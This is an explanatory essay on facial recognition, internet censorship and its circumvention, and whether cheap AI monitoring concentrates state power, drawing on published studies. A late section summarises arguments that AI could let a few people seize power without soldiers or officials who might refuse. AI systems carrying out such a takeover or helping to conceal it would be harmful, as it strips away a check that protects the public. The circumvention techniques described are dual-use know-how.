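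American immigration agents can now scan faces with a phone instead of a fixed camera, and make-up offers little protection when an agent can order someone to stand still and look at the phone. In July 2025 Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using technology built for border crossings to identify people in the street, including protesters. A year later Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE planned to give an app for checking immigration status to perhaps more than a thousand other agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) gives the figure as over 1,200 local police departments in 32 states, and says the database has 250 million entries. Some local police already had access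 by June, according to Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

### When the software names the wrong person

Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* says that more than three million faces passed the force's cameras in a year and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The force reported one false alert in Croydon, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that it hadn't released the full evaluation. Live systems avoid the worst of the base-rate problem from the last section by using a strict threshold and a fairly short watchlist. An officer can also compare the photo with the person in front of them.

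An earlier annual report counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. But chance alone is a poor explanation. About one Londoner in seven is black, and even if black people had made up 40% of those passing the cameras, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve them by chance only about once in 80 times. A watchlist with many black people on it could explain part of the gap, since the software mostly confuses people who look alike.

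Face searches after a crime do much more damage. They return the most similar faces in the database even when the culprit isn't in it, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. A system that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers would return about 16 wrong candidates from 16.5 million records and 250 from 250 million.

Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in jail after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, had used the software to identify a man filmed selling a stolen car, and it flagged Richardson as an "85 percent match". That number measures how alike two faces are, and is a poor guide to the chance that they belong to the same person. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed that he had been at work. Lancaster (2026) reports in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail* that Richardson lost his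 job, his house and custody of two of his children, and that the American Civil Liberties Union has identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of bad matches.

Others have had similar experiences. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports that Jacksonville's police also arrested a father. The case cost him $45,000, and a court ordered him to be separated from his daughter. A woman from Tennessee spent six months in jail and is suing. Her complaint says that police in North Dakota treated a match alone as grounds for arrest, according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

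In November 2026, British inspectors also found that some investigators didn't know that a match from a retrospective search is only a lead, and that some uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising a report in *The Guardian*, adds that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In earlier tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the search software at one setting produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. The government's response, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, said that police training and procedures protect the public from this bias.

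## Who has been winning the contest over internet censorship?

A government that blocks websites also disrupts its own banks, shops and universities, whereas a police force that adopts better face recognition pays for little beyond the software. This disruption has held censors back more than any shortage of computing. For most of the past twenty years, people determined to reach a blocked site could usually find a way, while small obstacles kept nearly everyone else out. Since 2025 Russia and Iran have relied more on cutting connections or letting only approved sites through. These methods defeat almost every tool for getting around censorship, but they also disrupt the country far more.

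### How a national filter works

When someone opens a web page, the browser looks up the site's numerical address in a directory, the domain name system. It then connects to that address and sends an opening message, which normally includes the site's name in readable form because one address may serve thousands of sites. Encryption begins only after that.

A censor can interfere at each step. It can return a false address from the directory, order internet providers to drop traffic to listed addresses, or read the site's name in the opening message and break the connection. It can also look for patterns that reveal a banned tool, a method called deep packet inspection. If it suspects that a foreign server is helping people get round the filter, it can connect to that server and see how it responds, which is called active probing. *Advancing Obfuscation Strategies to Counter China's Great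 Firewall* (2025) lists all of these as methods used by the Great Firewall, China's national filter.

Most of China's filter works on copies of the traffic. When it finds a forbidden name or word, it sends forged messages that make both computers close the connection. Bock, Hughey and colleagues (2019) explain in *Geneva* that handling every packet directly would give the censor more power but need more computing and slow the network. A filter that works on copies generally lets through whatever it can't interpret.

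Cheap encryption has made it harder for censors to block individual pages. Until 2015, they could block Wikipedia's article on the Tiananmen Square massacre without blocking the rest of the site. Wikipedia then began encrypting every page, so censors could see only that somebody was visiting Wikipedia and had to block all of it or none. A 2017 Harvard study found that worldwide censorship of Wikipedia fell after the change, though China blocked every language edition in 2019.

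### How people get through

The simplest tool for getting around censorship is a VPN, which encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a server abroad that fetches the blocked pages. This hides which sites the user visits, but a censor's filter can still read the server's address and may recognise the VPN's pattern of messages. In 2022 Diwen Xue and colleagues worked with an internet provider that had a million users. They identified over 85% of connections made with OpenVPN, a popular VPN program, with hardly any false alarms.

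To hide server addresses from censors, Tor has unlisted entry points called bridges and gives each user only a few. But any method of telling a stranger where a server is will also tell a censor posing as one, and cheap AI personas make it easier to pose as many strangers.

Another way to get around blocking is to use addresses that don't last. Tor's Snowflake system sends traffic through the web browsers of volunteers, who join by installing an extension. A relay disappears when its volunteer closes the browser, so a censor's list of addresses soon goes out of date. The connection resembles a video call, so a censor who blocked all such traffic would also block real calls.

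Developers disguise the traffic in two ways. They can make it look like something the censor permits, which is difficult because the copy has to match even the quirks of the original. In 2012 China and Ethiopia detected Tor by the unusual list of ciphers in its opening message. Developers can also encrypt every byte from the start, so that the traffic looks random and has no pattern to match. Shadowsocks, a tool popular in China, does this.

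Satellite links such as Starlink avoid the country's network entirely, but users need a dish that the police can find.

### Hiding behind Google

A tool is safest when the censor can't block it without blocking something the country needs. Signal's developers used this principle when Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates blocked the app. *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018), a post by Signal's founder under his online name, describes the technique, called domain fronting. The part of the connection that censors could read named google.com, while the encrypted request named Signal. Google's systems handled the two parts separately and passed the request on to Signal. Users only had to install the app. To stop Signal, the four governments would have had to block Google, and none did.

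Domain fronting never worked for Signal in Iran, because Google refused requests from there under its reading of American sanctions. In early 2018 campaigners pressed Google to change its mind. This led Google's managers to ask whether they wanted to provide cover for sites that whole countries wished to block, and a month later Google gave notice that it would end domain fronting. Signal's developers planned to switch to Amazon's network and hide behind Souq.com, a shopping site that Amazon owned. Amazon threatened to suspend their account and announced changes that ended the practice there too. According to moxie0, the censors "didn't have to do anything but wait". Amazon explained that malware could use the same trick, as Bateyko (2018) notes in *Week in Review*.

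In April 2018, Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram, which was moving between addresses rented from large cloud companies. Psiphon's *Why You Don't Need Google's Domain Fronting* (2018) describes how the regulator blocked an estimated 17 million addresses and disrupted Gmail. Telegram kept working, and Russia lifted the ban in 2020. The damage to other services had protected Telegram, even though the government was willing to cause a lot of it. Signal lost this kind of protection because it depended on companies that gained nothing from providing it.

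Engineers have since designed a way to encrypt the site's name in the opening message, which would make all the sites on a large host look alike. China blocked an early version in 2020, and Russia began blocking a later one in 2024. Few sites depended on it at the time, so blocking it did little damage. Like masks and anonymity networks, this protection depends on widespread use.

### China's filter for random noise

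In early November 2021, just before an important Communist Party meeting, Shadowsocks servers stopped working for people in China. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out why by sending test messages from servers in China to servers in the United States and recording which ones led to a block.

The filter did not try to recognise Shadowsocks. It looked at the first packet of data in a connection and let it through if the packet met any of these conditions:

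- Its bytes contained, on average, at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones among their eight binary digits. Random data average four.
- Its first six bytes were ordinary printable characters, such as English letters.
- More than half of its bytes were printable.
- It contained more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- It began like a normal web connection.

Otherwise the filter could block the connection, and would then usually cut the user off from that part of the server for up to three minutes. Applying the rules only requires counting, which a machine can do very quickly.

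Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado, where they expected almost no circumvention traffic. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of them. Even at that rate, if one connection in 1,000 went to a circumvention server, the rules would block about 6,000 ordinary connections for every 1,000 circumvention connections.

China reduced the damage by applying the rules narrowly. Of 5.5 million foreign addresses that Wu and colleagues tested, 98% were unaffected, and most of the rest belonged to companies that rent servers to individuals. Even at the affected addresses, the filter blocked only about 26% of the connections that broke the rules, chosen at random. This cut false alarms to about a quarter but hardly helped Shadowsocks users, because someone who makes ten connections has a 95% chance of losing at least one and then being cut off.

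Once developers knew the blocking rules, they could get round them easily. One fix made the first few bytes printable characters or copied the start of a normal web connection. Wu and colleagues sent it to developers on 13 January 2022, and three had added it by the next day. A second fix added extra ones or zeros to each packet, then shuffled the bits in an order that only the user and the server knew. At worst it made a packet about 18% longer. Both fixes still worked in February 2023. One provider that adopted the first went from completely blocked in Iran to serving 850,000 people there a day.

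Wu and colleagues warned that the censor could defeat the first fix fairly easily, for example by skipping the opening bytes. The censor had not done so after a year, perhaps because of limited staff or the risk of more false alarms. Slides from a later talk by Wu under the same title show this form of blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, though China had begun another kind in October 2022. The developers won the technical contest, but most users had no fix for the first ten weeks of blocking, much longer than the four-day Party meeting.

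### Automating both sides

That delay arose partly because someone had to notice a new block, run tests to infer the rule and write a way round it. Bock and colleagues automated some of this work in 2019 with Geneva, a program that evolves evasions. It randomly combines four operations on a packet (copying, altering, splitting and dropping it) and tries the combinations against a filter. It then keeps the best, and mixes and mutates them for another round.

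One kind of evasion sends a fake "hang up" message that travels far enough to reach the filter but expires before it reaches the website. The filter stops tracking the conversation, but the conversation continues. In laboratory tests Geneva, a program that searches for evasions, rediscovered 30 of 36 published ones within hours. The other six needed operations it didn't have, such as pausing between packets. It also found new evasions that worked in China, India and Kazakhstan. Censors had already disabled several older evasions, and Geneva could modify some of these so they worked again.

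Generative AI can also help disguise internet traffic. *One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) treats a stream of traffic as a picture and uses an image-editing model to make it look harmless, following a written instruction. It reports that obfs4, a Tor disguise that resembles random noise, gets past filters that look for known patterns but is easy for statistical programs to spot. Even if the traffic looks harmless, the server must also respond convincingly when a censor probes it.

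Censors can train programs on traffic too, and cheaper chips let them examine more of it in more detail. But false alarms remain a problem. A program that was right about 99.9% of ordinary connections would wrongly block about as many connections as there were circumvention connections in the example above. Better software can reduce false alarms, and a state that cares less about broken connections can accept more of them. Cheaper computing therefore helps this kind of censorship less than it helps officers identify a face or an author, because officers can check a doubtful match later and a filter has to decide immediately.

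### Judging posts and flooding the rest

Censors have more to gain from AI on domestic social media, where they can read everything. Chinese users have long used puns to get past keyword filters. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that China's censors often left criticism of the government alone but deleted posts that might bring people together in the street. Telling the two apart takes judgement, so it used to require human readers.

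Suppose a platform carries a billion posts a day and a person needs ten seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take about 350,000 people working eight hours a day. A small model that processed 500 tokens per post, including its instructions, would cost $50,000 a day at ten cents per million tokens, or about $18 million a year. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked database of 133,000 examples, apparently prepared for a Chinese language model that would flag sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. The leak didn't show who had built the database or whether anyone was using it.

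Governments can also drown out a subject without deleting anything. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the Chinese government wrote about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly cheerful distractions from awkward topics. A small model could write that many posts for about $9,000, at 50 tokens each and 40 cents per million tokens, though the accounts that publish them would cost much more.

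AI companies can also filter answers before a user sees them. China requires public chatbots to follow official ideology, and people who ask one about a banned subject may never search for a foreign site. But an open-weight model from abroad can fit on a memory stick and run offline. Such a model can describe the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, though not protests that happened after it was trained.

### Filtering for export

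A government can now buy an internet filter instead of having its own engineers build one. One supplier is Geedge Networks, founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of the Great Firewall. In September 2025 an activist group published 572 gibibytes of internal files from Geedge and a related laboratory. The company's foreign customers included Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Geedge also tested its systems in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu. Its staff in China ran foreign systems remotely, and students at the laboratory had access to data about internet users in customer countries.

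Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6.9 million working website names from the files and tested them in China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They found 298,955 blocked sites that appear on neither of the two lists researchers normally use to measure censorship, partly because their list is nearly seven times as long as the longer of those two. The files also contained lists of VPN servers and the output of programs for finding more. Geedge had a system that took VPN apps apart to learn which addresses and patterns to block.

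Like a face-recognition company, Geedge can solve a problem once for all its customers, so a small state gets a filter it couldn't have built. Developers of circumvention tools also share their fixes, such as the one that went from China to Iran. But leaks hurt a shared supplier, because developers can learn from the files what Geedge can detect.

### Do people want to get through?

Free tools for getting around censorship do little good if few people use them. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports an experiment on this with 1,800 university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang gave some of the students free tools for 18 months and left the others behind the firewall. For the first four months, they also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about the sites and then with quizzes for small prizes.

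Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that nearly half of the students given free access to the uncensored internet never used it. Fewer than 5% of those who received no encouragement used it to read foreign news. Students encouraged with prizes went from almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. Fear of punishment is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of interest, and most students seem to have underestimated what they were missing.

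Reading foreign news changed students' opinions. Stanford SCCEI reports that students exposed to it had 21.3% lower trust in the government and were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad. But they were no more likely to plan to protest, and they passed on little of what they learned. If a student knew about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. With three roommates per reader, a story read by 5% of students would reach only about 7%.

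Chen and Yang's simulation suggests that China's censorship could survive if many more students got free access, but not if all of them were also encouraged to use it. The students were young, educated and living in the capital, so they may have been more curious than the average citizen. If so, demand is probably even lower among other citizens, but the changes in the students' opinions are harder to generalise.

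The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains why a leaky filter can serve a government well. In testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, she divided censorship into fear, which threatens punishment, friction, which makes information harder to get, and flooding. Friction doesn't stop determined people, but it puts off the less determined, who may not notice the censorship. *Behind the Great Firewall*, in China Books Review, cites her figures that only 30% of Chinese internet users knew the firewall existed and only 5% had got past it. During Chen and Yang's experiment, VPNs cost at most $25 a month, and the government left most of them working for most of the year because businesses needed them. It disrupted some of the cheaper ones during the annual session of parliament.

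Friction fails when a block suddenly takes away something people already use. China blocked Instagram in late September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Within two days, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. The VPNs people installed to get their photographs back also gave them access to other blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block increased the number of people in China who visited Twitter and Facebook, which had been blocked for years. In an interview with the Open Technology Fund, one of the researchers described a jump in views of Chinese Wikipedia pages on Tiananmen Square and Communist Party leaders. New Twitter users were discussing the Hong Kong protests about a day after they joined.

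### Who pays for the way out?

Much of the cost of getting round filters falls on people who earn nothing from it. Computing has made it cheap to disguise traffic, but somebody still has to pay for servers and bandwidth. The Open Technology Fund, financed by the American government, pays for VPNs that are free to users in censored countries. For a decade it supported about nine million users a month, and in 2024 its president said that the number had more than quadrupled, largely because of more users in Russia and Myanmar. Its budget was then about $40 million a year, so even if it had spent everything on VPNs, the cost would have been about a dollar per user per year.

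That is cheap, but a single decision can end it. In March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media, which passes on the money, cancelled the fund's grant, then reversed itself after the fund sued. China has many small commercial sellers instead, nicknamed "airports", which *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) examines. These sellers don't depend on Congress, but their customers have to find a seller, pay and trust the seller with their traffic.

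### When the state stops looking for tools

Filters normally allow everything except what the censor has listed or detected. An allow-list instead permits only approved sites, and the filter drops everything else without needing to understand it. Even a perfect disguise no longer helps, because the traffic still has to go to an approved address. Geneva can't evolve a way around the filter either if it checks every packet's destination. The rule needs hardly any computing, and false alarms don't trouble the censor, who has already decided to block everything off the list.

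Russia has been building such a list since 2025 for use when it cuts mobile internet. Officials say the cuts are mainly meant to stop Ukrainian drones from navigating by mobile networks. Approved services include government sites, banks, shops and domestic social media. People have tried to hide banned material behind approved sites, as in domain fronting, except that the government now decides which sites they can use as cover. In August 2026 the digital ministry moved against listed sites that carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

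Pedler (2026) reports in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* that Amnezia, a VPN provider, counted 80 internet disruptions in 36 Russian regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. Amnezia sells a way around censorship, so it has a commercial interest in the count. Some cuts now hit several regions or operators at once, but wired connections often stay up. A man in Vologda region told Pedler that he communicates with his mother by changing the name of his Wi-Fi network.

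Between internet shutdowns, Russia makes it inconvenient to reach blocked services such as WhatsApp. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes a Moscow designer who turns on a VPN to chat with friends abroad, turns it off to buy a train ticket because the railway's website rejects VPN users, and picks up a second phone for messages from clients. Eckel's *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN. What Could Go Wrong?* reports a proposal for a government-run VPN. That could let businesses reach foreign sites while the state monitored them, which would make blocking every other VPN less disruptive.

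Shutdowns make censorship visible to people who had never looked for a banned site. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) reported in June that Russians had gone back to cash and paper maps, and that lifestyle bloggers, schoolchildren, pro-war reporters and regional governors had complained about the shutdowns. By Hobbs and Roberts's reasoning, this kind of censorship risks driving annoyed users to look for ways around it, although an allow-list leaves them fewer tools to try.

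Iran has gone further, following the weeks-long shutdown in January 2026 with one that lasted 88 days, from 28 February to 26 May. If the second shutdown reduced output over that period by 2%, in an economy worth roughly $400 billion a year, it would have cost about $2 billion, several times the cost of having a model read a year of the country's phone calls. Iran lowers the cost by keeping domestic banking and other services running on a national network and leaving some institutions connected to the outside world.

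In June, after Iran's internet connection returned, Habibinia (2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*) described slower service than before and said that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN. A government spokesman has since admitted that officials deliberately slow the internet, citing war conditions and cyberattacks (Radio Farda, *رئیس مرکز ملی فضای مجازی مدعی شد سامانه‌هایی برای مقابله با استارلینک*).

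Starlink is the main way round an internet shutdown, but in October the head of Iran's National Centre for Cyberspace said that the country had disabled Starlink terminals during the January protests. InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026) notes that users reported serious interference at the time, but that Starlink was still one of the few ways to get online. His claim therefore looks exaggerated.

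Another official was less confident. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that on 30 September the deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. That would stop factories and darken homes, but a car battery could run Starlink's smallest terminal for several hours.

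## Does cheaper monitoring concentrate power?

Cutting off the internet is an expensive way to stop a protest that has already begun. A government would rather find the organisers beforehand, and cheap monitoring seems to make that possible. People who worry about this expect protests to become harder to coordinate as organisers are exposed early. They also expect software to take over the watching and judging, so that rulers need fewer informers and officials, which leaves fewer people in a position to refuse an order or leak it. Power would then be concentrated in fewer people, who could decide and coerce with less consent from everyone else.

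The best studies of whether cheaper monitoring concentrates power cover the years before 2021, when states had cheap cameras and databases but no language models to analyse what people wrote. They provide fair evidence about how monitoring affects organisers and protest, but much less about whether rulers can stop relying on people.

### Finding the organisers

A ruler who can't tell his determined opponents from mild grumblers has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance with pensions and clinics. If he can identify the determined ones, he can arrest them instead, which costs less. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, tested this idea using China's Golden Shield, a police programme that linked population databases, monitoring of websites, and identity checks in hotels and stations. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the government booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted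 their local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

Police forces completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare how counties with and without it changed. In areas that finished the first phase by 2005, spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew by 4% to 12% more than elsewhere. The second phase added street cameras in 660 counties between 2008 and 2012. Arrests of political activists then rose by about 0.1 per county per year, against an average of 0.13, so they nearly doubled. Across the 660 counties, that is only about 60 extra prisoners a year. The database lists only known cases, so the true number may be higher, but a state that can identify organisers may also need to jail few people.

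People who never protested also lost out. In counties with the first-phase system, annual security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more than elsewhere, while welfare spending grew by 31 million less and agricultural spending by 10 million less. Xu concludes that a better-informed dictatorship makes its citizens worse off.

By 2017 the gap in arrests between counties with and without the cameras had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. The monitoring would have succeeded in the first case and stopped working in the second, but the data can't show which happened.

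### Do protests become rarer?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied Chinese police purchases of face recognition. They combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government procurement records, which included 28,023 contracts between security agencies and face-recognition firms. After a quarter with more unrest than usual, local police bought more of the software.

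The effect of police AI on unrest is hard to measure, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI, a fairly large difference between areas, reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools.

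The estimate of a quarter is uncertain, and in the simplest version of the calculation the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about a half. Beraja and colleagues counted contracts and didn't measure how officers used the software, and they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Unrest that depends on the weather may also be easier to prevent than unrest over a serious grievance. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against coronavirus lockdowns despite the cameras. Police later traced participants and searched people's phones for VPNs and Telegram, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

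The purchases also paid for better technology. Two years after winning its first security contract from an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers. The contracts also made firms three times as likely to begin exporting, so the purchases one government makes out of fear of protest help to supply other governments.

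Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people who have no intention of protesting. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China leads people to police themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and learn what goes unpunished. AI might reverse this by letting officials follow up far more minor offences, but nobody has tested that yet.

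### When both sides' tools improve

These studies measure what the state gained from its own tools, but citizens were also getting cheaper ways to organise. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled both at once. A government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventing an opposition from forming. The opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. The government falls only if prevention fails and the opposition then succeeds:

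Chance that the government falls = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

Here S(r) is the chance that prevention works, and G(p) is the chance that an opposition wins once it has formed. Better technology makes effort cheaper for both sides. Dragu and Lupu prove that the government then puts more effort into prevention, even if the technology helps only the opposition, because a government that expects more organising does more to prevent it. The chance that the government loses power can rise or fall.

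For example, suppose that S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and that effort costs the government ar²/2 and the opposition bp²/2. If each side makes its best choice given the other's, then r = 1/(1 + ab) and p = a/(1 + ab).

| Government's cost (a) | Opposition's cost (b) | Chance that prevention works | Chance that an opposition wins once formed | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10% | 30% | 27% |
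| 2 | 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 44% |

As both costs fall from 3 to 2, the government becomes less secure, but further equal falls make it much safer. Someone who saw only the first fall might conclude that technology favours protesters, as many people did during the Arab uprisings of 2011. In the last row, only the opposition's costs have fallen, from 2 to 1. Dragu and Lupu prove that a fall in the opposition's costs alone always leaves the government worse off, which helps to explain why governments ban VPNs and encrypted apps but welcome cameras.

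They also warn against taking a fall in violence as a sign of progress, because violence can fall when police stop protests from forming.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that repression always discourages the opposition and never angers it. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested, and police killed at least 19 of them on the first day. The prime minister resigned the next day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* describes how digital repression can provoke a backlash and damage a ruler's reputation. Quiet surveillance avoids much of this danger.

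### Does the state need fewer people?

Beraja and colleagues found that local police hired fewer officers in the year after buying face recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the most direct evidence that AI replaces staff. But Xu found that spending on police and courts rose after the Golden Shield. The two results are compatible, because better information reduces the work of monitoring but creates more work for police and prosecutors who act on it.

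China also still relies on people alongside technology in its neighbourhoods. *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how the government merged digital tools with grassroots organisations. Officials divide towns into "grids" of a few hundred households, each with workers who visit residents, settle disputes and report problems. State media put their number at 4.5 million in 2020, or one for every 310 inhabitants. Many of them do useful work that has little to do with politics, but their number shows that a state with excellent cameras still chooses to employ a lot of people.

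Rulers have a reason to prefer software to informers, because informers can do lasting damage. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) measured the damage that the Stasi's informers did in East Germany. Each Stasi district office decided how densely to recruit, while the central government decided nearly everything else, so the study compared counties on either side of district borders. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, over a third of the average, lowered residents' trust in strangers after reunification by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also lowered monthly income by 84 euros, raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points, and reduced interest in politics.

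Surveillance like the Stasi's can weaken people's ability to act together for years after it ends. Stasi informers were colleagues and friends who betrayed people's confidence. Cameras involve no such betrayal, so a government that uses them might learn as much while doing less harm to trust and to the economy. AI personas in chat groups could make people suspicious of each other again, because members would have to wonder whether a new friend was a police program.

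Software can also carry out decisions. In June 2022, depositors who had lost access to their savings at rural banks in China's Henan province planned to protest in Zhengzhou. Local officials turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red, the colour meant for people at risk of spreading the coronavirus. This barred them from public transport and most buildings, so police did not have to stop them at the station. But the depositors compared phones and complained online, and the city had to punish five officials.

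### The people who can refuse

Rulers have sometimes lost power because the people they relied on would not use force. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The Stasi had gathered a lot of information about the opposition, and the authorities had thousands of police, soldiers and militia ready, but local leaders let the march pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 2024, according to Reuters, Bangladesh's army chief told the office of the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, that his soldiers would not enforce her curfew. She fled the country the next day.

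In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If AI systems could do this work, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could seize power with very few helpers, even in an established democracy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly argues that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders and that people often have limits to their cruelty, whereas AI systems might have none.

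A surveillance programme that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. Suppose an unlawful programme needs 100 officials, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI cuts the staff to ten, the chance rises to about 82%. Real officials influence one another, and security services try to recruit people who won't talk, but Snowden alone was enough to reveal the NSA's programmes.

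Monitoring alone wouldn't complete this change, because a model can do the work of a translator or an analyst but can't use physical force. Amodei is concerned about four tools together, which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists as swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers on strategy. *AI-enabled coups* also focuses on systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. The studies of Chinese cameras provide little evidence about such systems.

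AI also adds company executives to the people who can refuse to help, because a government that uses a company's model needs the company's cooperation. Apple's withdrawal of a feature from Britain shows that a company may resist an order. But a few executives are easier to pressure than thousands of officers, and a government that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre doesn't need that cooperation.

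Officials who remain in the process may not use their power to object. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds approving each target that a system called Lavender picked out in Gaza, even though they knew it was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli army denied relying on the system in this way and said that analysts checked each target independently. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared Lavender with five other systems, including Flock's cameras and the face recognition on Moscow's underground. In both democracies and autocracies, they found staff who skipped the checks meant to keep people in control, and rules too weak to deter misuse. They chose the six systems because they had good public documentation, so they can't say how common these failures are.

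### What rulers misread

A ruler with cheap monitoring may still misunderstand his citizens, because people who know he is watching change what they show. In a study published in 2024, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked Chinese citizens directly whether they supported the Communist Party, and more than 90% said they did. The researchers also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, which concealed each person's view of the party. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%.

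A model trained on such people's posts will learn their caution too. Eddie Yang, another political scientist, calls this the "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses, the less its data reveal about what people think, and the worse its AI predicts dissent. Xu makes the related point that governments have a reason to keep arrests quiet so that citizens keep speaking freely. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that autocrats who trust AI could end up hearing their own assumptions repeated back.

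This objection is stronger for opinions than for behaviour. A citizen can praise the party online, but she will find it much harder to fake whom she meets, where her phone is at night and what she buys. People are also more candid in private conversations with friends or an AI assistant than in surveys. A ruler's ignorance doesn't necessarily protect anyone either, because a ruler who believes in a conspiracy that doesn't exist may jail more people than a well-informed one would.

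A state's capacity to act limits it more firmly, though how firmly depends on the action. The imaginary security service in an earlier section could compile files on 500,000 protesters for $50 million. Sending two officers to visit each protester for an hour would take a million hours of work, or 500 officers for a year, and cost another $50 million. Most governments could afford to frighten everyone on such a list. Imprisoning them all would be much harder, since it would take 100,000 guards at one guard for every five prisoners.

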